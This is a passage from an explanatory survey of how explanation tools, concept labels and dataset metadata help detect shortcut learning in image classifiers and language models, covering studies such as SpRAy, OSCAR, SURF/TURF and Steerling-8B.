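3. Group the similar ones by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. If the heatmaps formed k groups with nothing in common between them, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. A large gap after the first few eigenvalues therefore suggests how many strategies the model uses.
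4. Look at some images from each group to see what they share.

SpRAy produced four groups for horses. One showed a horse and rider, and another showed hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two were based on the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so other photographs had to be padded. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

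### A test with planted shortcuts

A few successful discoveries don't show how often explanation tools miss a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in training data. They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and dog photographs sorted by breed. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

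They also checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes, then measured the share that the model moved to the class with the planted signal. They classified a model as faulty if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

Three measures compare the explanations of the two kinds of model:

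| Measure | What it compares | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal explanation that marks only the signal | The tool finds the shortcut if the developer supplies a suitable image |
| Unknown signal | The faulty and the normal model's explanations of an ordinary image | Ordinary images give the developer no warning |
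| False alarm | The normal and the faulty model's explanations of an image with the signal | The tool seems to find a shortcut in a model that doesn't use it |

For heatmaps, the score is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The scores for the hand X-rays were as follows, with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients grouped together because they did about equally well:

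| Measure | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

Heatmaps of tagged images usually marked the tag, but heatmaps of blurred images gave little sign of the blur, even though the models depended on it. Guided backpropagation was best at marking the tag but was also the most prone to false alarms.

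Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal, but the scores for that measure are hard to interpret. A score of 0.35 means that the faulty and normal models' heatmaps looked fairly different even on ordinary images. That difference doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because two normal models trained from different random starting values would also produce somewhat different heatmaps. A developer with one suspect model also usually has no normal model to compare it with.

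TCAV's results depended on which concepts the researchers tested. For the hand X-rays, they tested the planted signals and six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist. TCAV detected the planted tag and stripes, but not the blur. The scores for the six regions did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models, so testing only those regions would not have revealed the fault. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

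Influence functions could also expose a known signal. When the test image had the tag, more of the top-ranked training images had it too for the faulty model than for a normal one. But the faulty model looked better on a common check of such rankings, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose because all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

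### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate a dog breed classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on spurious signals, and the others did not. They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV results, training images ranked by influence, or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

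| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. The explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Participants who saw influence rankings gave a median rating of 3 in every condition, so the rankings don't seem to have helped them tell the models apart. With a warning, only the participants who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model.

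The study's participants judged dog breeds, and a quarter of them had never interacted with a machine learning model, so radiologists or experienced developers might do better in their own fields. Medians on a five-point scale also hide a good deal of variation. The whole paper covers only images and a handful of methods, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to other kinds of data.

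### Why ordinary images hide a shortcut

To find the tag with a heatmap, a developer has to look at an image that contains it, and compute the heatmap for the class that the tag predicts. A small example shows why other images don't help. Suppose that the tag covers nine pixels in a dark corner, and that the network adds

5 × max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉ − 8)

to the score for one class, where each p is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. With the tag present, all nine pixels are 1 and the network adds 5 points. Without it, they are all 0 and the network adds nothing. A slight change to any of the pixels would still add nothing, so the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also give zero, as they do for any black pixel.

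SHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, could do better here. If a fifth of the images in the data carry the tag, filling the corner with values from these images adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on average. The empty corner would then score 0 − 1 = −1, which might lead a developer to ask why an empty corner matters. This works only if the data used to fill the corner include tagged images.

A highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut either. Even for normal models, the heatmaps of tagged images resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores of 0.41 to 0.63 for the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dogs. The tag's sharp edges may be one reason, since guided backpropagation tends to trace edges. To check for a shortcut, the developer therefore needs to remove the tag and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

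Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag without suspecting it, but it helped that their photographs contained the tag and that it was easy to see, in a corner away from the horse. They also had a second classifier for comparison. The unknown-signal measure assumes that the developer sees only images without the signal, which is realistic when the shortcut comes from a hospital whose images the developer doesn't have. A developer who can examine the training images is more likely to find the shortcut. Even so, explanations seem more useful for testing a suspected shortcut than for finding an unsuspected one.

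### Turning a finding into labels

More recent methods search for shortcuts more systematically. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extends the Reveal2Revise framework. Its four steps are to reveal a shortcut, represent it inside the model, revise the model, and evaluate it again. The extension uses the first two steps to label the data, so experts don't have to search every image by hand.

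One of their datasets has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. Rulers often appear beside malignant lesions and colourful plasters beside benign ones, so a classifier may learn to rely on them. For rulers, the labelling works as follows:

1. Cluster the model's explanations for one class and look for unusual groups. SpRAy on ordinary heatmaps is poor at finding rulers because they can lie anywhere in the image. Clustering the relevance scores of an internal layer does group these images together.
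2. Use the images in that group to find a direction h for "ruler" in the model's activations, as TCAV does for a concept.
3. Give every other image x the score s(x) = h · a(x), where a(x) is its activations. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels, recompute h and repeat.
4. Compute a heatmap for s(x) instead of the diagnosis, to show where the ruler is.

The result is a label for each image and a rough outline of the ruler. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the ranking in step 3 had an AUC of 0.97 in one layer of a ResNet50 network but only 0.76 in an earlier layer, so the choice of layer matters. Some of the highest-scoring unlabelled images contained rulers or pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. The outlines were less reliable. When Pahde and colleagues added a black circular border to some images, like the view through a microscope, the models responded mainly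 to its edge, so the outlines missed most of the black area.

A search for unusual behaviour can miss a shortcut that a model uses often. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the heart recordings for one condition. The affected recordings formed a group, but it was too large to stand out as unusual. Another method, which describes a model's typical strategies as well as its rare ones, did expose the noise. An unusual group may also reflect sound medical reasoning that the model seldom uses, so an expert has to decide which groups reflect shortcuts.

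Once the images have labels, developers can train the model further with a penalty for using the shortcut:

L = L_class + λ (∇g(a(x)) · h)².

L_class is the ordinary training loss, g is the part of the network that turns activations into the output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large if a small step along h would change the output much. To test this repair, Pahde and colleagues planted artefacts in one class of the training images, then added them to test images of every class. The table gives accuracy on those test images before and after the repair:

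| Planted artefact | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin lesions | 28% → 76% | 27% → 31% |
| Timestamp, digestive tract images | 62% → 96% | 42% → 42% |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 44% → 79% | 25% → 31% |

The repair worked well for ResNet50 and changed that model's accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point. It did little for the vision transformer, a newer kind of network, even though the transformer's average sensitivity along h fell to zero for all three artefacts. A developer who checked only that number would have thought the repair had succeeded. The transformer may have kept the same information in other directions.

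Another repair, which penalises the gradient at the artefact's pixels, did better on the vision transformer, raising accuracy to 59% for the circle and 54% for the timestamp. However, it needs an outline of the artefact, so it can't be used for a change in brightness that affects the whole image.

### Shortcuts that people cannot see

People can't see some shortcuts even in images that contain them. For example, neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that make this possible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares the model under investigation with a model that predicts the sensitive attribute, such as sex, and a reference model that does the original task but learned from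 data balanced by that attribute.

OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their average attribution. The median rank across all images gives each model one overall ranking. If the suspect model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the model that predicts sex. Some resemblance is normal, since both may focus on the middle of the image, so OSCAR removes whatever the reference model's ranking can explain. For a suspect model T, a sex model S and a reference model B, this partial correlation is

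ρ(T, S given B) = [ρ(T, S) − ρ(T, B) ρ(S, B)] / √[(1 − ρ(T, B)²)(1 − ρ(S, B)²)].

Suppose the rankings of T and S have a correlation of 0.6. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with B, their partial correlation controlling for B is only (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.22. If each has a correlation of 0.2 with B, it is (0.6 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.58, which is much stronger evidence of a shortcut.

Achara and colleagues trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in 10,000 chest X-rays. In 99.5% of the images, the patients with fluid were women and those without it were men. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions, and fell towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions to the training data. Only the suspect model seemed to rely heavily on the patient's sex, but a linear probe could not show this because both the suspect and reference models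 contained the information. In ResNet50, the probe recovered the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the suspect model and 0.91 from the reference model.

OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation. To test these maps, Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the marked regions when the model ran, and measured accuracy for the group on which the model did worst. For ResNet50, this raised accuracy from 21% to 75% on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. It made little difference on the chest X-rays, where accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% in another network, possibly because the cues to sex are spread across the whole X-ray and the fluid appears in different places in different patients.

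The method requires roughly aligned images, a label for the sensitive attribute and enough data to train a balanced reference model. The developer does not have to see the shortcut, but still has to suspect a particular attribute.

### Accidental patterns in a language model's training data

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. The combined data can also teach patterns that nobody intended. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, the model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

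They built a tool called SURF to find such failures. The user describes a kind of failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user, but does not need to guess what triggers it. SURF combines up to five properties of prompts, such as formal wording or a scientific topic, and a language model writes prompts that have them. The model under test answers, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Each property a then receives the weight

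w(a) = sum of the scores of the worst failures whose prompts have property a.

The next round uses properties with high weights more often, so the search gradually concentrates on whatever triggers the failure.

Murray and colleagues collected 75 results for each model and kind of failure. In the search for wrongful contradictions, 52% of the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were real failures, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. SURF had selected these prompts because they appeared to cause failures, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use. The failures usually recurred in tens of percent of attempts after the prompts were reworded, so they were not flukes. They became much rarer when the models were given the long instructions that Anthropic normally gives its Claude models.

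A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause of a failure. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. A language model first lists ten properties of every training prompt and ten of every response. When Tülu 3 fails, TURF identifies the properties that make its answer wrong, finds the 1,000 training responses that match those properties most closely, and counts the properties that their prompts share.

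For example, Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formally worded prompts with code that nobody had asked for. Of the 1,000 matches for responses with extensive code, 831 had prompts with elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset.

Another pattern reduced Tülu 3's accuracy. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. The dataset's responses often used a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invented the library's output. Adding LaTeX to mathematics problems without changing their meaning made Tülu 3 use the library 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. A shortcut like this can distort a benchmark score by making it depend partly on how the questions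 are typeset.

TURF's counts are evidence of a pattern in the data, but not proof that the pattern caused the failure. They also aren't adjusted for how common a property is overall. If 83% of all training prompts had elaborate vocabulary, a random sample of 1,000 would give a count of about 831 anyway. To establish causes, Murray and colleagues changed the data and trained new models.

One of these experiments examined roughly 250 training prompts that asked when someone invented something they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with responses that corrected the mistake. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the 250 prompts made such denials rarer, and so did adding questions about true inventions with correct answers. All the new models still rejected over 90% of the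 false claims. The 250 prompts came from a dataset of about 11,000 that taught the model to push back against users, and leaving out the rest of that dataset reduced the denials further. The failure therefore came partly from a combination of datasets, which reviewers might have missed if they had checked each dataset separately.

The other experiment concerned the phrase "I hope it is correct", which followed 93% of two-part mathematics problems in the training data. Models trained without the phrase never used it. When the training data mixed problems with and without the phrase, the proportions affected how often the model wrote it.

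These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Later stages of Tülu 3's training strengthened some accidental patterns and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no simple way to predict which. They also couldn't trace the commercial models' failures in the same way, because TURF needs the training data. The paper shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects many correct sums, but it doesn't identify the training examples that caused this.

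## Labelling training data so that explanations can use the labels

Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's unwanted code to one coding dataset because they knew which dataset each training prompt came from. Other explanation tools depend on such records too. Suppose an influence method lists the 100 training X-rays that most affected a diagnosis, and a developer sees nothing unusual in them. If the records show that 83 of the images came from a hospital that supplied only 30% of the training data, the developer can test whether the model is using signs of the hospital as a shortcut.

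Different records help with different questions:

| Kind of metadata | Examples | Question it lets an explanation answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Hospital, website, document title, licence | Where did the influential examples come from? |
| Collection conditions | Scanner, date, whether treatment had begun | Does the model respond to the subject or to the way someone recorded it? |
| Annotator and label history | Who or what assigned the label, when, and under which instructions | Did the model learn a fact about the subject or a habit of the annotator? |
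| Group | Patient, age band, sex, dialect | For whom does the model fail? |
| Concept | "Chest drain", "legal text", "formal tone" | Which human-recognisable properties does the output depend on? |

The timing of treatment is an example of a collection condition. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) point out in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that a model relying on chest drains, the tubes Zech and colleagues warned about, does worse on patients who have not yet been treated, the ones who most need a diagnosis. A record of whether treatment had begun would let a developer test treated and untreated patients separately.

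Records of who labelled each example matter because annotators differ. Suppose two radiologists see similar patients, but one marks 30% of the images as pneumonia and the other 15%. If each reads images from a different scanner, the model will learn to associate one scanner with pneumonia. A heatmap might highlight the border on that scanner's images, and a developer might conclude that sicker patients use that scanner. To find the real cause, the developer needs to know who labelled each image and, ideally, to have some images that both radiologists labelled.

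Patient ID numbers allow researchers to compare X-rays of the same patient. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find pairs with the same diagnosis, one with a medical device in view and one without. It trains a small network to give the two images similar internal representations, so that the device matters less. These pairs would also be useful for explanation. If a model's output changes between the two images, the device may be the reason, and testing this doesn't require greying out part of an image. However, the patient's condition may also have changed between the images.

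A label can describe a whole dataset, one example, or part of an example, and an explanation can't be more precise than the label it uses. If a developer knows only that a dataset combines images from two hospitals, no tool can count how many influential images came from each.

### Datasheets and Croissant

People who reuse a dataset usually learn about its metadata from its documentation. In 2018 Gebru and others proposed datasheets for datasets, in which the makers answer questions in prose about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. The makers of the pneumonia dataset could have warned in a datasheet that most of one hospital's images came from portable scanners at the bedside.

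Croissant, released in 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. It extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines. A Croissant file gives details such as the dataset's creator and licence, lists the data files, and describes how records and fields are arranged in them. It can also state what a field means, for example that one column holds the label. An audit tool could use such a file to find the hospital column, if the dataset's makers included one, and report results for each hospital automatically. However, a valid Croissant file can still contain wrong values.

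Many records are incomplete. Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section the site recommends, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about bias would go, tended to contain the least text.

A complete description may also be wrong. Longpre and others traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative and compared their licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases and had error rates of more than 50%. A licence is relatively easy to check, because the original is usually public. Outsiders have no comparable way to check which hospital an X-ray came from, and Boland and colleagues note that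 hospitals collect metadata inconsistently. Even developers who know which shortcut to worry about may be unable to afford accurate labels for it.

### How wrong labels hide a fault

A small example shows how much damage errors in metadata can do. Site A has 400 patients with a disease and 100 healthy ones, and site B has 100 with the disease and 400 healthy ones. A model recognises the site from the image and, without using any information about the patients' lungs, classifies everyone at A as diseased and everyone at B as healthy. It classifies 800 of the 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 80%.

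The developer has to split the results by both site and true diagnosis to see that the model misclassifies all 100 healthy patients at A and all 100 diseased patients at B. Splitting by site alone doesn't show this, because the accuracy is 80% at each site.

Now suppose that the records give the wrong site for a random 20% of patients. The images are the same, so the model's outputs don't change, but the developer's results do:

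| Healthy patients | True site A | True site B | Recorded as A | Recorded as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 400 | 160 | 340 |
| Cleared by the model | 0 | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| Share cleared | 0% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

Of the 160 healthy patients recorded at A, 80 were really there and 80 were at B. The model cleared all of the 80 at B and none of the 80 at A, so it appears to clear half of the healthy patients at A. A developer might attribute the remaining difference between the sites to more complicated cases at A.

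The distortion is larger than the error rate because B has four times as many healthy patients as A. If a share e of the site labels is wrong, the model appears to clear

400e / [100(1 − e) + 400e] = 4e / (1 + 3e)

of the healthy patients at A. This is 4% when 1% of the labels are wrong and 17% when 5% are wrong.

A developer who knows the error rate can recover the true counts. Let a and b be the true numbers of healthy patients whom the model cleared at A and B. The table then gives two equations, 0.8a + 0.2b = 80 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 320, whose solution is a = 0 and b = 400. Rechecking a random sample of records could provide the error rate, which is a good reason to publish the result of such a check with the data. The correction assumes that errors are equally likely for all patients. It would be wrong if, for example, clerks mostly mislabelled patients who were difficult to diagnose.

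Errors in the diagnoses would not have hidden this fault, because the model classifies every patient at A as diseased, whatever their recorded diagnosis. How accurate a field needs to be therefore depends on the fault the developer is looking for.

Nadir and colleagues grouped the photographs in ISIC 2020, a skin cancer dataset, by diagnosis and by whether a ruler was in view. A simple classifier had an average accuracy of 98.2% but an accuracy of 0% in its worst group. The rulers may not be the reason, because fewer than 2% of the lesions in this dataset are malignant, and a model that called every lesion benign would produce the same two figures.

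The results for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays are better evidence that group labels help. The images for each diagnosis were divided into two groups, with and without a medical device, and one group held about 98% of the training images. The simple classifier's accuracy in its worst group was 35.6%. Giving the rare groups more weight in training raised this to 71.0%, and the full method in *SpurCon* reached 73.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the labels in a simple way. The labels were estimates. Experts labelled a few images of each kind, and software gave every other image the label of the kind it most resembled. Rough labels can evidently be good enough for repairing a model, although the two-site example shows they can be too rough for auditing one.

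### How common label errors are

Wrong labels are common even in widely studied datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets and had people check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. These labels were for the main task, such as identifying the object in a photograph. Fields like the scanner or the site probably get less scrutiny. If they were wrong just as often, the model in the two-site example would appear to clear 12% of the healthy patients at A.

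Label errors also affect training data attribution. For a classifier that gives an image a probability p of showing pneumonia, the size of the image's gradient is proportional to |p − y|, where y is 1 if the label is "pneumonia" and 0 if it is "healthy". With p = 0.95, this factor is 0.05 for a correct label and 0.95 for a wrong one. The mislabelled image's gradient is 19 times as large, which tends to move it up an influence ranking. If the network has memorised the wrong label, however, p will be close to 0 and the image will no longer stand out. A ranking with mislabelled images near the top helps someone who wants to find and correct wrong labels, but it may puzzle a radiologist who expects typical cases of pneumonia. People can also use explanation tools to correct metadata. Pahde and colleagues, for example, found rulers that earlier annotators had missed.

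### Labels that are correct but misleading

Labels can be correct but too broad to reveal a fault. The X-ray dataset that Nadir and colleagues used has a column for "support devices", which covers any medical device in the image, but no separate column for chest drains. Suppose a model diagnoses a collapsed lung whenever an image shows a chest drain. Among patients who have a device but no collapsed lung, perhaps 5% have a drain and the rest have pacemakers or other devices. The model's false alarm rate for patients with devices is then 5%, which looks acceptable, but it is 100% for those with drains.

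Combining datasets can create another problem if they define a category differently. One hospital might count only drains and pacemakers as devices, while another also counts the cables of a heart monitor. In the combined data, an image that shows cables but no drain or pacemaker is labelled "device" only if it comes from the second hospital. If a developer uses these labels to find a direction for "device" inside a model, as TCAV does, that direction will partly represent the hospital. Boland and colleagues cite evidence that models can use such cables as a sign of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, so an audit might need to distinguish cables from other devices.

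Metadata can also get into the input, where a model can use it as a shortcut. The metal token in the corner of an X-ray is one example. In a 2008 data-mining contest on breast cancer, patients' identification numbers predicted the disease, apparently because the records came from institutions with different numbers of cancer cases. Developers can avoid this by storing metadata in a separate table and linking it to the examples by a random key. They can also measure the risk by training a second model on the metadata alone. Zech and colleagues did a simple version of this test when they ranked patients by hospital.

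Finally, labels from an AI model reflect that model's judgments. If the model tends to label blunt criticism as "hostile tone", an explanation based on its labels will report hostility where a human reader would not. This problem is becoming more important because the datasets that language models learn from are too large for people to label.

### Steerling-8B and its labels

The largest attempt so far to label a language model's training data for the sake of explanation is Atlas, the system behind Steerling-8B. Guide Labs, the developer of both, described them in August 2026, and all the results here are its own. According to Madsen and colleagues, Atlas works as follows:

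1. Take a sample of 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic texts, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Divide them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens.
2. Have a language model from the company Mistral tag each chunk with short phrases for its topic, purpose, tone and details. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
3. Group tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Discard groups that don't fit together, name the rest and merge near-duplicates. Together with some fixed lists, this left 33,732 labels. All but about 126 are concepts that describe content, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups, and matters relevant to AI alignment.
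4. Train a smaller model to assign these labels, and run it on a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 11 billion chunks.

The labels are positive only. If a chunk lacks the label "contract law", either the chunk isn't about contract law or the system missed the topic, and the data do not show which.

A language model rated how well the labels fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags scored 3.62 on average and the concepts 3.50. The smaller model's labels scored only 2.94 on new chunks, and Steerling-8B learned from labels of this kind. Madsen and colleagues count a score of 2 as a success, and by that standard about 95% of the new chunks passed on average. But the rating instructions define 2 as a weak or tangential connection, so a chunk can pass with labels that barely apply to it.

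The judge was the same Mistral model that had written the tags, checked the groups and named the concepts. If that model mislabels blunt criticism as hostility, it will probably also rate the wrong label as correct. People also rated samples of 50 chunks, and their scores were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's, which suggests the judge's scores were not too high overall. But 50 chunks are too few to show which of the 33,000 concepts the model consistently gets wrong.

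### What people made of the concept names

Madsen and colleagues therefore tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they collected the words most typical of the chunks with that label, using the ratio

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

A word that makes up 2% of the words in those chunks and 0.1% of all words has a lift of 20. Nine people saw only the words, suggested a name, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave a clear yes in 55% of cases, were undecided in 27%, and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%.

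Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers had chosen them, so the participants were not approving every plausible name.

This is reasonable evidence that the names suit the word lists. It is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because the word lists came from chunks that Atlas had already labelled. If Atlas mislabelled blunt reviews as "hostile tone", the typical words might be "terrible", "waste" and "awful", and people might well accept "hostile tone" as a name for them. To find such errors, people would have to read the chunks and decide whether each label applies.

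### How much of a prediction the concepts explain

Steerling-8B has a layer that turns its internal state into a sum of three parts before it predicts a token. One part comes from the named concepts and another from about 100,000 unnamed ones that the model developed in training. The third is a remainder. As in the original concept bottleneck models, the final step is linear, so the raw score of a token y is an exact sum:

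score(y) = named(y) + unnamed(y) + remainder(y).

An exact sum does not rule out concept leakage, however.

Madsen and colleagues measure the share that the concepts explain as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|).

On average, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the score after the main training and 89.3% after instruction training, leaving a remainder of about 12% and 11%. The explained share includes unnamed concepts, which Atlas doesn't describe. The share that passes through named concepts must therefore be smaller, but the reported average doesn't show by how much.

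The absolute values can also make the remainder look less important than it is. If the named concepts add 4 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the remainder adds 1, the formula gives 7/8, or 87.5%. But the token's score is only 2, and half of it comes from the remainder. The overlap between the named and unnamed parts, which should be close to zero, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, making it harder to tell which part is responsible for an output.

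The concept labels describe chunks, but the model needs an activation for every token. During training it combines the activations k of the tokens it is predicting in a chunk into one probability:

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

One token with a high activation is enough to match the label, as intended. But 100 tokens with an activation of 0.03 each give a probability of 95%, so the model can also match the label without locating the concept in any particular token. Explanations for whole chunks are therefore better supported than explanations for single words. A later stage of training used about 400 million tokens with their own concept labels, mainly so that users could steer the model by strengthening or weakening a concept.

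### What the concept layer costs

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, about 11% below the mean of six open models of similar size. Those models' averages ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, and their developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computation to train them. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 26% below the mean of five other models, whose averages ranged from 27.9% to 55.4%.

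These gaps can't be attributed to the concept layer alone, because the models also learned from different data, and Steerling-8B fills in missing tokens in blocks, while most of the others write from left to right. Madsen and colleagues isolated the layer's effect better by training smaller models with and without it. They found no sign that the layer reduces performance more as models get larger. The models with the layer even improved slightly faster as computation increased, but this may be partly because the layer hampers the smallest models so much. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose other parts have 10 million, and about 4% in Steerling-8B.

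Removing the remainder would raise the explained share to 100% by definition. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, but performance fell too much, so they kept the remainder.

### Similar documents are not sources

Steerling-8B can also return training chunks for any passage it writes. Madsen and colleagues state that these are similar chunks and that the method doesn't estimate whether they caused the output.

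The similarity ranking also depends partly on a separate, smaller model, which produced the representations of the 11 billion chunks in the index. A small network translates Steerling-8B's internal state into that model's representations before the search. This doesn't fully meet the researchers' requirement that an interpretable model's retrieval use its own representations, so that the ranking reflects what the model treats as similar. When the researchers searched for 1,000 chunks that were already in the index, the right chunk was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but it doesn't test the translation, because those searches didn't need it.

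### Teaching a model to name its sources

Provenance labels can also be put in the training text, so that the model can learn to cite the documents it learned from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, and its identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document.

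They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite an identifier. The test questions came from the other half. When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite the right one, presumably because it had linked the identifier to the whole text and not to single facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly.

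Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative that needed less computation put the identifier at the end of each document and had the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Both versions also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

The identifiers contained surnames, so the model could have guessed them from the question. To check this, Khalifa and colleagues compared questions about different people with the same surname, and found that the model's ten most likely identifiers hardly overlapped. When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, the model's first choice was still right 39.8% of the time, so most of its ability did not depend on such clues.

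Real documents are much harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used titles as identifiers and trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B, on web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and newly written fictional documents. Adding the title at the end of each passage achieved little. Their own method, active indexing, adds artificial questions and answers of two kinds. Some questions name a document and ask about a fact in it. Others ask about facts from several documents, and the answers cite the titles. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct:

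| Documents | No added documents | Title at the end | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| New fictional documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

For Wikipedia and web pages, any cited document that supported the claim counted as correct, but for the other two only one particular document did, so some citations counted as wrong may have been acceptable. Still, the best method got most citations wrong, and it required seven times as much artificial text as original text. The model could choose only from real titles, so its wrong citations named documents that exist, and a reader might not suspect an error.

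The high starting figure for Wikipedia is another case of metadata providing a shortcut. Wikipedia titles are mostly names of people, places and things, so a model can cite "Warsaw" when answering a question about Warsaw without remembering any article. Huang and colleagues used the fictional documents to test for such guessing. On average, 207 of the 6,822 titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the right title did. When the experiment used only these documents, 55.9% of citations were correct when the right title was easy to guess and 40.0% when it was hardest. Guessing therefore helped but doesn't explain most of the result.

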